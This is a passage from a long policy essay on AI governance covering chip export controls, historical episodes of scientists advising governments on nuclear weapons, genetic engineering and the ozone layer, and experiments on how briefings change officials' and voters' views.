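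The effect on the quality of Chinese models is much harder to measure. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used H800s for its widely admired V3 and R1 models. The first rule allowed those chips, so the models are poor evidence about the effect of the later rules. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) argues that scarcity encouraged Chinese companies to develop efficient models that anyone can download and run, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) links the controls to faster progress in Chinese chipmaking. Both effects are plausible, but Chinese companies already had reasons to economise, and China wanted its own chip industry before 2022. Chinese developers also train models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), which CNAS (2026) says lets them keep the gains from each new American generation. A Chinese model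 can therefore score well even if the controls have seriously limited its developer's computing power.

### Money and public contracts

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided tens of billions of dollars for American chipmaking, including TSMC's factory in Arizona and Samsung's expansion in Texas. In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel, without a board seat, largely in exchange for grants it had already promised. These measures affected where companies make chips and who pays for the factories, but not how anyone tests AI. A public stake in a frontier developer could give officials information or votes, but it would also give the government a reason to want the company to grow. The Treasury's 25 per cent charge creates a similar conflict, because the government's revenue rises with sales to China.

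Washington also restricts American investment in Chinese AI and chip companies. A December 2025 law added supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the restricted technologies, and officials have 450 days to put it into effect, according to Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026). The restrictions may make it more expensive for Chinese developers to raise money, but they set no safety conditions.

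Procurement can affect safety practice directly, because a customer can specify how a product must behave. The same year's defence bill requires the Pentagon to write standards by June 2027 for the performance, testing, security and ethical use of the AI models it buys (Geltzer, 2025, *What The NDAA Means For AI And Cybersecurity*). Suppliers would then have a commercial reason to meet those standards. A military buyer will probably care a lot about reliability and security, but may treat a model's refusals as faults, as the Pentagon did with Claude.

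### Electricity and land

A data centre needs planning permission and a connection to the electricity grid, so state and local governments can delay even a company that has all the chips it wants. Both became political issues in 2026, with a pause in Texas in August and ballot measures on data centres in November. According to WilmerHale, candidates in the midterm elections campaigned on rising electricity bills, which many voters blamed on data centres.

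Refusing a permit changes when and where a developer builds, and usually the cost. It does not require the developer to test anything, and the developer can rent computing power elsewhere while waiting. A local government could in principle make a permit depend on an independent safety audit, but the company might choose another state. People who want to slow AI down may still welcome the delay, but blocking one site does little to slow AI unless power is scarce everywhere, and it could do harm if it pushes training to a country that inspectors cannot enter.

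### Why these levers weaken

A fixed legal threshold covers less as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the computing power needed for an equally good model falls by two-thirds each year. The training run that took 29,000 chips would take about 1,100 after three years, and the law would no longer cover it. Officials could lower the threshold, but they would have to watch many more companies, including some whose models are not dangerous.

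Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are generally thought to be only a few months behind the best closed ones. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that chip controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. China also cannot recall copies held abroad. Chip controls matter more when a danger depends on running thousands of copies at once, because that still takes a lot of chips.

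Governments also want the benefits of AI for themselves. Trump regards the industry as critical to global competition and as an engine of the American stock market, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). His 2025 AI Action Plan called for stricter enforcement of chip controls on rivals, as well as more access to computing power at home and more exports to allies. A larger American lead could give American developers time for safety work, but no chip rule requires them to spend the time that way.

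### What safety researchers asked for

Safety researchers have mainly asked for ways to see and limit large training runs. Biden's short-lived reporting order came closest to this. The other levers mostly arose from military rivalry, industrial policy, the Pentagon's needs as a buyer or local politics. Some governance researchers did welcome the chip controls, as the start of a system to prevent the spread of dangerous AI.

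The two sets of aims overlap mainly on location tracking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that export controls depend on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale and detect when someone diverts it, but do not give them the means to do either. Congress wants tracking in order to stop smuggling to China. The same technology could help countries verify an agreement to limit AI, such as the one in *AI 2040*. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, yet around the time of the December hearings Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use software that can locate its chips. Inspectors would still need a way to tell a frontier training run from ordinary work, because a chip's location does not show what it is computing.

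## What happened when scientists went to governments before

Long before AI became a concern, scientists warned governments about dangerous technologies and sometimes urged governments to build them. The best-known cases, from 1939 to 1987, concern nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and the ozone layer. Governments usually heard the scientists out, but the scientists had much more success when they offered a state something it wanted than when they asked it to give something up.

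### Einstein's letter

The physicist Leo Szilard began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in the early 1930s, before anyone knew of a process that could produce one. He patented the idea in Britain and asked for the patent to be kept secret, mainly to interest the military, but the military did not fund his research. After the discovery of fission around the end of 1938, he asked other physicists not to publish work on chain reactions. American, British and Danish physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot in France published anyway.

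Szilard then helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt. Their letter of August 1939 warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany seemed to be working on this, and said the United States should do the same. Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of Roosevelt, presented it to him more than two months later, on 11 October, and won him over at breakfast the next day, according to OSTI's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*. In *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein* (1939), Roosevelt said he had set up a board to investigate, with members from the Bureau of Standards, the Army and the Navy.

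The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History calls the letter "vital" to the American bomb programme. The historian Alex Wellerstein disagrees in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, which Grace conducted for MIRI in 2014. He points out that Roosevelt's committee only paid for experiments, and that by about 1941 the Americans had concluded that a bomb was probably too hard to build during the war. That year British scientists reported that the United States could build one without great difficulty. The American committee's chairman did not pass the report on, so a British visitor explained it to Vannevar Bush, a senior science administrator. Bush then took over the research and sped it up. The bomb-making programme began only in late 1942. Wellerstein doubts that the letter had much effect on the date of the first bomb, though he admits that this is speculation.

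His account explains the three-year delay better than the popular story does. Einstein wrote to a busy president that a bomb was conceivable. An official who could redirect the research learned from the British report that a bomb was practical. Germany's programme did not get far, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known it would fail, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*.

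### The Franck Report and the Baruch Plan

In June 1945 seven scientists at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, tried to influence how the government would use the weapon. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed to prevent a nuclear arms race. It proposed demonstrating the bomb first, in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. It also suggested rationing uranium under international control. The scientists expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

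James Franck took the report to Washington for Henry Stimson, then Secretary of War. An aide falsely told him that Stimson was away, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Stimson may never have read it. The committee he chaired had already recommended using the bomb without warning, and repeated this recommendation on 21 June (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). In the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945), four scientists advising the committee, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, head of the Los Alamos laboratory, saw no acceptable alternative to military use but recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon beforehand. A later petition by Szilard gathered 136 signatures at two laboratories, but neither Stimson nor President Truman saw it before Hiroshima.

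The Chicago scientists were late and had poor access to decision-makers, but better timing might not have helped. The government had spent $2 billion on a weapon it wanted to use, and the scientists it trusted most disagreed with Franck. By then, the government could also use the bomb without the Chicago group's help.

After Hiroshima the scientists could speak publicly, and for a few months they had a lot of influence. About thirty went to Washington in late 1945 to lobby over who should control atomic energy in the United States. They opposed a bill backed by the military, and in 1946 Congress gave control to a civilian commission.

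They also wanted international control. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, had raised the idea with Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944, and Churchill accused him of coming close to "mortal crimes". By March 1946 the State Department had a detailed plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, drafted largely by Oppenheimer. A United Nations agency would own the world's uranium and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. It would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would gain too much if the agreement collapsed.

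Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan. Baruch added swift punishment for violators to the plan, removed the great powers' veto over that punishment, and required a survey of Soviet resources before the United States gave up anything important. The Soviet Union responded by proposing to destroy all atomic bombs first. In December 1946, ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

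*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the scientists lost their influence. News of Soviet spies broke in February 1946 and turned the public against sharing information. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, had more access to secrets than anyone else and persuaded Truman that the American monopoly would last a long time. Secrecy rules had kept Bush, Szilard and others who knew better from challenging him earlier. The scientists disliked Baruch's appointment but could not respond effectively because they were outside Truman's inner circle. Oppenheimer had made a bad impression on Truman, who called him a "cry-baby scientist".

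The scientists' plan also had a technical flaw: it relied partly on "denaturing", a treatment meant to make reactor fuel useless for bombs, which other scientists soon pointed out was impractical. Zaidi and Dafoe advise technical experts to study politics, and suggest that shaping the political debate may be worth more than a little extra research. The Baruch episode supports this only weakly, because by their own account the plan failed for several reasons, including growing mistrust between the two powers, and each might have been enough. Bush, who was experienced in Washington politics, could not save international control either.

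### Arms control and Pugwash

Scientists had more success after they stopped trying to abolish nuclear weapons. In the late 1950s physicists, economists and strategists at American universities and the RAND Corporation, a military think tank, developed the idea of arms control. They wanted the two superpowers to keep their weapons but limit those that might tempt either side to strike first. They were especially worried about missile defences, because a country that felt protected might be more willing to attack, and its rival would build more missiles to get through.

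In *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Emanuel Adler argued that members of this group changed how the American government saw its interests, partly by taking government jobs, and then helped spread the same ideas to Moscow. One channel was the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides had met privately since 1957. Jerome Wiesner took part in Pugwash before becoming President Kennedy's science adviser. The Soviet leadership was slow to accept the argument about missile defence. When the American defence secretary put it to Premier Kosygin in 1967, Kosygin found it strange that anyone would object to weapons that saved lives. Five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each of them to two defended sites.

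It is hard to tell how much of this the scientists caused. Missile defences were expensive, might not have worked, and faced strong opposition in the US Senate, so both governments had other reasons to limit them. Adler's best evidence is that Soviet officials came to use arguments that American experts had made years earlier, but officials can adopt an argument to justify what they already want.

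Governments were more willing to sign arms agreements they could verify. In 1963 they banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance, but left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences needed no inspectors because satellites could detect large sites. The scientists' access to government did not last. President Nixon abolished his science advisory committee in 1973, after some members publicly opposed his projects, and President Reagan announced a new missile-defence programme in 1983 after consulting few scientists.

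### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student at MIT, tried to influence governments from outside by calling on the United States and the Soviet Union to both stop all testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons at the same time. She thought most people avoided campaigns about single weapons because these involved technical arguments and one-sided concessions.

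*Freeze AI!*, an article in The Nation that urges AI campaigners to copy the nuclear freeze movement, describes how far that movement got. Voters in three Massachusetts districts approved a freeze with 59 per cent of the vote in 1980, and later ballot measures, which covered about a third of the American electorate, passed almost everywhere. An estimated million people marched in New York in 1982. The next year the House of Representatives passed a symbolic resolution by 278 votes to 149. But Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze, lost 49 states to Reagan in 1984, and neither the American nor the Soviet government ever adopted one. Randy Kehler, who had organised the first ballot measure, regretted allying with politicians who had backed the freeze only to show their dislike of Reagan.

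The article argues that public pressure nevertheless pushed Reagan towards the later treaties that greatly reduced both arsenals. There is some evidence for this. White House officials privately saw the movement as a serious threat, and Reagan began to say that nobody could win a nuclear war. But there were other possible causes. Reagan wrote in his diary that a television film about nuclear war had depressed him, and Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, had his own reasons to cut spending. Reagan's defenders add that a freeze would have stopped him from deploying missiles in Europe that he later traded away. *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* (Rothman, 2026) quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who called the freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity".

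In December 2026 the advocacy group Irreplaceable used the freeze as the model for a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development, according to AP. The group's earlier *Our Plan* aims for binding American rules by 2030. One of the freeze's main strengths was that its demands applied equally to both rivals, and a halt in America alone would lose that. The plan also calls for every politician to endorse the group's demands in the 2028 election year, which could repeat the problem Kehler described.

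### Genetic engineering in America and the Soviet Union

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. The group also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee and write guidelines.

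About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), which compares the conference with the debate over AI, notes that it offered safety guidelines and recommended that research continue. NIH issued its own rules in 1976, requiring stricter containment for riskier experiments. The rules bound any institution that took NIH money for such work, and companies generally followed them voluntarily. Congress considered more than a dozen bills to regulate the research, but many biologists lobbied against them and none became law. NIH relaxed its rules over the following years because the feared dangers did not appear.

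The biologists kept more influence than the atomic scientists had. They could begin the pause themselves because few laboratories could do the experiments. They asked for rules that the government could attach to its grants, and they were asking to continue research that the government wanted. Asilomar is therefore better evidence that scientists can regulate their own work than that they can persuade a state to give up a technology.

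The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda, although Soviet scientists attended. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had already urged his country's leaders to apply molecular biology to weapons. According to Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme who moved to the United States in 1992, Ovchinnikov used discoveries in Western journals to make his case. The government agreed and created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes. The weapons programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, and it grew most after the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning such weapons.

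Ovchinnikov may have cared less about weapons than about getting money for Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind after the state suppressed genetics for decades. Military funding could pay for modern laboratories. If so, his effort to help biology also let the military decide what much of the research was for. The evidence about his motives comes largely from former insiders, and many records remain secret.

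The Soviet Union already had biological weapons, so Ovchinnikov only had to offer its generals a better method. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system to detect violations. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992.

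### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer that shields life from ultraviolet light. They told the press and Congress that governments should ban CFCs in spray cans. Manufacturers disputed the science, but many consumers stopped buying the cans, and the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978.

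International limits took another nine years. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. Two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by the end of the century. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the Antarctic discovery was not the basis for the agreement, because nobody had yet proved what caused the ozone loss. But the discovery drew public attention, and after scientists established the cause, governments agreed to phase out CFCs altogether.

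The protocol gave scientists a lasting role by requiring governments to review the limits against a new scientific assessment at least every four years. Compliance was also easier to check than in most arms agreements, because governments reported their production and scientists could measure the gases in the air. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

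Industry also had less to lose than it first claimed. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs but earned only about 2 per cent of its revenue from them, and it was developing substitutes. In 1986 it announced its support for international limits.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Did the state already want the technology? | Did the scientists control a scarce input? | Was the request specific? | Could others check compliance? | Result |
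| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Einstein's letter, 1939 | Not yet, but it feared Germany | Their expertise | Fairly: support uranium research | Not relevant | A small committee |
| Franck Report, 1945 | Yes | No | Yes: demonstrate the bomb first | A demonstration, yes; uranium rationing, only with inspectors | Rejected |
| International control, 1946 | Yes, on both sides | Their expertise | Yes, in great detail | Only with intrusive inspection | No agreement |
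| Limits on missile defence, 1972 | Yes, but with doubts about cost and results | No | Yes | Yes, by satellite | A treaty that lasted 30 years |
| Nuclear freeze, 1980s | Yes, on both sides | No | Yes | Tests and deployments more easily than production | No freeze; disputed effect on later treaties |
| Asilomar, 1975 | Yes, mainly for medicine | Yes: skills and laboratories | Yes: guidelines | Partly, through conditions on grants | Federal guidelines |
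| Soviet biologists, 1970s | Yes, for weapons | Their expertise | Yes: fund molecular biology | No | A huge secret programme |
| Ozone, 1987 | It wanted the products, which had substitutes | No | Yes: cut CFCs | Yes, by trade data and air samples | A treaty, later strengthened |

What governments already wanted explains the scientists' successes and failures better than whether they made a specific request. Ovchinnikov offered generals a better weapon, and the ozone scientists asked governments to give up a product that companies could replace. The atomic scientists of 1946 asked two rivals to give up the most powerful weapon in existence. Being specific probably helped, because officials could act on the request, but almost every group made a specific request, and the Franck Report failed despite being as specific as anything from Asilomar.

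Verification helped when governments were already willing to accept limits. The lack of easy verification made the biological weapons ban easy to violate, but having it could not have made the Franck Report succeed. Asilomar is the only case where controlling a scarce input clearly helped, and it helped for only about a year before other institutions took over.

On these points, AI looks more like nuclear weapons than CFCs. Governments want it for military and economic reasons, and it has no substitute. Safety researchers do not own the chips. Those at frontier developers have valuable skills, but if they all went on strike, the companies' other researchers could keep working. Since inspectors can count chips, a limit on chips has the best chance of resembling the missile-defence treaty.

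### How far to trust the comparison

Eight cases are too few to show which of the four factors matters most. Four yes-or-no factors can combine in sixteen ways, so even if every case had a different combination, half the combinations would remain untested. Five of the eight also concern nuclear weapons, and most involve the same two superpowers.

Another problem is that all the cases are well known. Historians write less about warnings that officials quietly accepted, or about predicted dangers that never appeared, so the famous cases may exaggerate both success and failure. Wellerstein says popular histories of the bomb turn Szilard into a visionary by leaving out his mistakes, and that institutions and administrators such as Bush mattered more than he did. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the Baruch Plan as a single observation whose outcome one large shock could have changed, so they try to learn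 from how people formed beliefs and made decisions along the way. This is sensible, but they know far less about decisions in Moscow than in Washington.

Private companies build most frontier AI, whereas governments owned and paid for nuclear technology in its early decades. A government that restricts AI would have to confront companies with money to lobby and customers who already depend on their products. It could also regulate those companies without giving up its own weapons, an option Truman did not have. The ozone case also involved private companies, but DuPont could survive losing its CFC business, while OpenAI and Anthropic have little business besides AI.

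Several scholars reject the nuclear analogy altogether. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that use it and summarises the objections. Kaushik, Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Stewart emphasises that AI is digital and hard to detect. Sepasspour adds that its development is fast and uncertain. Others point out that the world agreed after Hiroshima that atomic bombs were dangerous, whereas experts still disagree about AI.

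Hatz replies that comparing two different technologies can still be useful because it can show what will not work. For example, people who study the international nuclear inspectorate often conclude that a similar body would have difficulty monitoring software. This is a good reason to use nuclear history when designing treaties, but it is less help in predicting whether officials will listen to researchers, which depends on who advises them, what their rivals are doing and what they stand to lose. Hatz also notes that researchers have shifted from studying the 1940s to studying later arms control as AI has developed, and suggests that the most relevant comparison may change faster than they can study it.

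## Experiments on what changes the minds of officials and voters

Economists and political scientists have run experiments in which they chose at random which mayors, state legislators or congressional offices received a message. This lets them measure the message's effect, which historians can't do for a single event such as Einstein's 1939 letter. Officials often acted on information that reached them in a usable form, though nearly all the policies in these tests were much cheaper than restricting AI.

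### Brazilian mayors and tax reminders

In the most complete test, *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), the researchers worked with a national association in Brazil that trains and advises local governments. They invited 881 of the mayors attending its 2016 convention, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue. Another 937 mayors got no invitation. A local instructor told those who came that reminder letters had led more people in several countries to pay their taxes. She gave the size of the effects and showed an example letter, and each mayor left with a printed summary.

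Interviewers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which group each mayor had been in. In the uninvited group, 31.7 per cent of respondents said that their municipality sent reminders. The researchers compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones, and attributed the whole difference to the 37.9 per cent of invited mayors who had attended. Comparing attendees with absentees would have been misleading, because those who attended may have been keener than the rest.

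Attending raised the use of reminders by an estimated 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about zero to 21 points, so the true effect could be negligible or very large. An invitation alone increased use by about 4 points, or one extra municipality using reminders for every 25 invitations.

The beliefs of the mayors' tax officials about the letters also became more accurate, so the information seems to have spread within the town halls. But Hjort and colleagues can't say how much the research mattered, because a respected speaker who only recommended the letters might have been just as effective.

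In a separate experiment, 764 Brazilian officials guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores, saw the result of a real study, and guessed again. On average they moved about a third of the way towards the study's result, though about a quarter of them did not move at all. They gave more weight to larger studies, but the difference was much too small. One American study had 38 times as many participants as another. Under some simplifying assumptions, a perfectly rational reader would have given the larger study 38 times as much weight as the smaller one, relative to their earlier beliefs. The officials gave it about five times as much.

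*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) reports similar experiments with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. At the start, policymakers expected more from development programmes than researchers did, and were more confident in their expectations, despite knowing less about the programmes. Participants changed their minds more after good news than after bad, and mostly ignored how uncertain the results were. The Brazilian officials showed no clear tendency to respond more to good news, so that tendency may depend on the setting. In both studies, participants paid too little attention to the strength of the evidence.

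### Telling legislators what voters think

For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about spending proposals that the state legislature would consider in a 2008 special session. They sent a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than their colleagues to vote as their constituents wished. This evidence is unusually direct because the experiment measured a real vote. But New Mexico has only 112 legislators, and the experiment covered a single session.

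Such results are harder to interpret because legislators talk to one another. If a legislator who received the survey told a colleague who hadn't, the two groups would end up more alike and the experiment would understate the effect. *Information Spillovers* (Coppock, 2015) reanalysed the votes and concluded that the total effect was about twice the original estimate. The next year, Coppock (2016) withdrew the evidence for spillovers because a coding error had made every legislator appear equally close to every other in ideology. Legislators may still have passed the information on, but we can't tell from these data.

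A much larger attempt to inform legislators about public opinion failed. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 legislators to look up their constituents' views on a website. Despite repeated reminders, only 11 per cent did so in one experiment and 2.3 per cent in the other. Those who looked were no better than those who didn't at judging what their constituents thought.

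The New Mexico legislators received a few figures about a decision they were about to make, whereas Kalla and Porter asked legislators to find general information themselves. That probably explains part of the difference in results, although no experiment has compared the two methods directly. Correcting politicians' factual beliefs may also leave their opinions unchanged. According to a summary by the Niskanen Center, Adam Thal found that politicians overestimate their constituents' financial troubles, and that correcting them did not change their views.

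Legislators can also change voters' minds. In *How Do Citizens React When Politicians Support Policies They Oppose?*, Broockman and Butler had state legislators write to constituents who disagreed with them on an issue. The letters moved those constituents towards the legislator's position. A legislator who comes to believe that AI is dangerous therefore has some room to act before most voters agree.

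### Getting a meeting

In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman tested whether political donors find it easier to meet officials in person. A liberal campaign group, CREDO Action, asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members about a bill to ban a chemical. The members had all donated to political campaigns, but the group told only a random selection of the offices this. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when their offices had been told.

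Kalla and Broockman note in a summary of their work that these were ordinary donors without famous names. The experiment measured access, not votes, and covered only one party. The offices may also have taken the word "donor" as a sign that the group cared a lot about the bill.

*Do political donors have greater access to government officials?* (Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez) found no evidence that local governments in five states favoured donors when answering public-records requests. Officials must by law answer such requests, but a member of Congress can choose whom to meet. A researcher asking for a meeting, like CREDO's members, depends on that choice and may wait longer than a company whose executives give to campaigns.

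### An experiment with legislators on AI

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, 2023) tested messages about AI on American state legislators. Working with a think tank, the researchers emailed thousands of them. Some emails told a story about AI, some gave expert information, and others only introduced the think tank. The stories and the expert information attracted about equal interest, and both attracted more than the plain introduction. The researchers measured interest by such things as clicks on links, which show that a message got someone's attention but not that it changed what they would support.

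### What AI messages do to the public

Some critics argue that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions about jobs or loans. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*. In three experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. People in every group were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

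This is good evidence that worrying about one AI risk doesn't make readers worry less about another. It is weaker evidence about legislatures, where time is scarce. If a committee holds only one AI hearing in a year and devotes it to extinction, it has no hearing left for biased hiring software, even if its members care about both.

Worry also differs from willingness to act. In a preregistered trial with 3,467 British adults, published by Social Change Lab in March 2026, people read about different harms from AI, and researchers scored each harm by how willing it made them to act. Environmental damage scored highest, at 100, while job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38, and human extinction 14. The scores compare the harms with one another and don't measure the share of people who would act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but the total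 doesn't show which harm persuaded them. The news probably affected the results, since comments about child safety increased during a scandal over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok.

The trial shows which message recruits the most people, so a campaign group that wants signatures could reasonably choose to talk about power stations and water. But people angry about a data centre may only want it built elsewhere, and nobody has followed the recruits long enough to know whether they will later support rules on frontier AI.

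Longer conversations can have more lasting effects. In *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016), David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported an experiment with 501 voters in Miami. Canvassers talked to some voters for about ten minutes about transgender people and asked them to recall a time when someone had judged them for being different. They talked to the others about recycling. Prejudice fell in the first group, and the change lasted at least three months. In later experiments, Kalla and Broockman found that such conversations worked when people exchanged personal stories, and that arguments alone had little effect.

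Canvassers would find this hard to copy for AI, because nearly everyone can remember being judged unfairly but few people have a memory that resembles losing control of a superintelligence. More people could relate a conversation about a child's chatbot or a lost job to their own experience, though it might again lead them to support a different policy. Canvassing is also slow, because most people don't answer the door.

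### The "Intelligence Rising" games

Some researchers use a game to let officials and other players experience an AI race. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and technology companies competing to build extremely powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. A specialist in gathering expert judgement questioned the three senior facilitators about what they had seen.

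Companies in the games generally raced one another. They stressed safety when talking to governments and often neglected it in private. Governments made policy slowly, usually in reaction to events. They also stole model weights or trade secrets in almost every game. Players found cooperation difficult and usually achieved it only when a state stepped in, through partnerships with companies in the United States or nationalisation in China. A losing side sometimes attacked the other to stop it from using its AI. The facilitators became more worried about war over AI as the years went on.

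These observations fit the arguments that states will take control, but they add little independent evidence. The designers wrote a race into the rules, so the players' racing is not surprising. No comparison group played a version with, say, reliable inspections or slower invention. The evidence also consists of what was remembered and thought important by three people who wanted the game to raise awareness of catastrophic risks.

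Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. That makes it difficult to trust the players' portrayal of Chinese leaders, whom the facilitators describe as generally more consistent and rational about risk. The games are more useful for finding problems that planners have overlooked, such as the election of a president who abandons the plan.

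A game could still be a good way to brief officials, since people may remember several hours of making decisions longer than they remember a talk. Researchers could test this by randomly choosing which applicants play this month and which play next year, and questioning both groups in between.

### What carries over to a briefing on AI risk

The Brazilian mayors heard about one policy, with figures for its effect, and saw a letter they could copy. A researcher briefing a legislator could similarly bring one draft clause, an estimate of its cost, and the test result that prompted it. The experiment supports Segerie's advice to make specific requests, though a specific request does not guarantee success, as the Franck Report showed.

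Constituents' views seem worth including when a vote is near. A one-page summary of opinion in the legislator's own district, delivered by hand, is closer to what worked in New Mexico than a link to a national survey, which resembles what Kalla and Porter tried. The survey questions have to match the bill, because a voter who wants AI to be safe may still oppose a particular limit on training.

Researchers should be careful when giving officials numbers. An official who hears that the chance of catastrophe is between 5 and 50 per cent may remember only one of the figures, or treat a single expert's guess like the result of a large trial. It would help to say plainly what the estimate is based on, and then ask the official to explain it back.

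The findings on the mayors' tax officials are an encouraging sign that a briefing can reach the people who carry out a policy. The donor experiment suggests that who requests a meeting affects who attends. A constituent who knows the subject might therefore have more success than a better-known expert from another state, although neither experiment compared the two.

There is less evidence on repeated briefings than their popularity among campaigners suggests, and none of these experiments compared a series with a single briefing. In Brazil, one session had detectable effects more than a year later. Repeated meetings may still matter more for AI because the technology changes and legislators' staff leave.

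The size of the Brazilian effect probably won't carry over to AI policy. Reminder letters cost little, have no organised opponents, and bring in money that mayors already wanted. About a third of municipalities were already using them, and researchers had tested them in several randomised trials. A limit on training frontier models would cost large companies a lot, might help a foreign rival, and addresses a danger that nobody can measure in a trial. The 10-point estimate is a better guide to cheap measures, such as a standard form for reporting AI incidents, than to a pause.

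### An experiment that nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have compared briefings on AI's power with briefings on loss of control, although this is the test most needed to help resolve the dispute about backfire. American state legislators would be suitable participants because there are 7,386 of them and their bills and votes are public.

A nonpartisan association could invite officials to a session on new technology at its annual conference. A computer would assign people to rooms only after they arrived, so the researchers could compare everyone who attended. The same speaker would give each briefing on a different day.

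| Room | Briefing | What it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison | How to protect state computer systems from fraud | Shows what legislators do without hearing about advanced AI |
| Power | How fast AI is improving and what it could do for the economy and defence | Shows whether awareness of AI's power leads to support for building it faster |
| Power and control | The same facts in brief, then the evidence that developers can't reliably control their models | Shows whether the warning changes that response |

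Every legislator would leave with the same list of model bills. Some would fund AI development or speed up the building of data centres, and others would require tests, incident reports or limits on training. Over the following week, the association would record which bills each legislator asked for help drafting. Over two years, the researchers would count the bills each one sponsored and record how each one voted.

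Suppose 30 per cent of legislators in one room ask for help with a restrictive bill, and researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 40 per cent in another. With the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect), each room needs

7.84 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 353 people.

The three groups need about 1,060 people, or 14 per cent of all state legislators. That is more than the 11 per cent who opened Kalla and Porter's website, so the organisers would probably have to include legislative staff or run the session for several years. Randomising invitations, as the Brazilian study did, would require far more people. If only 38 per cent of those invited came, a 10-point effect would shrink to 3.8 points when averaged across everyone invited, and the three groups would need about 7,070 people, nearly every state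 legislator in the country.

The researchers would also have to account for colleagues talking to each other. They could assign everyone from the same chamber to the same group, but the experiment would then need more participants because people in one chamber resemble one another.

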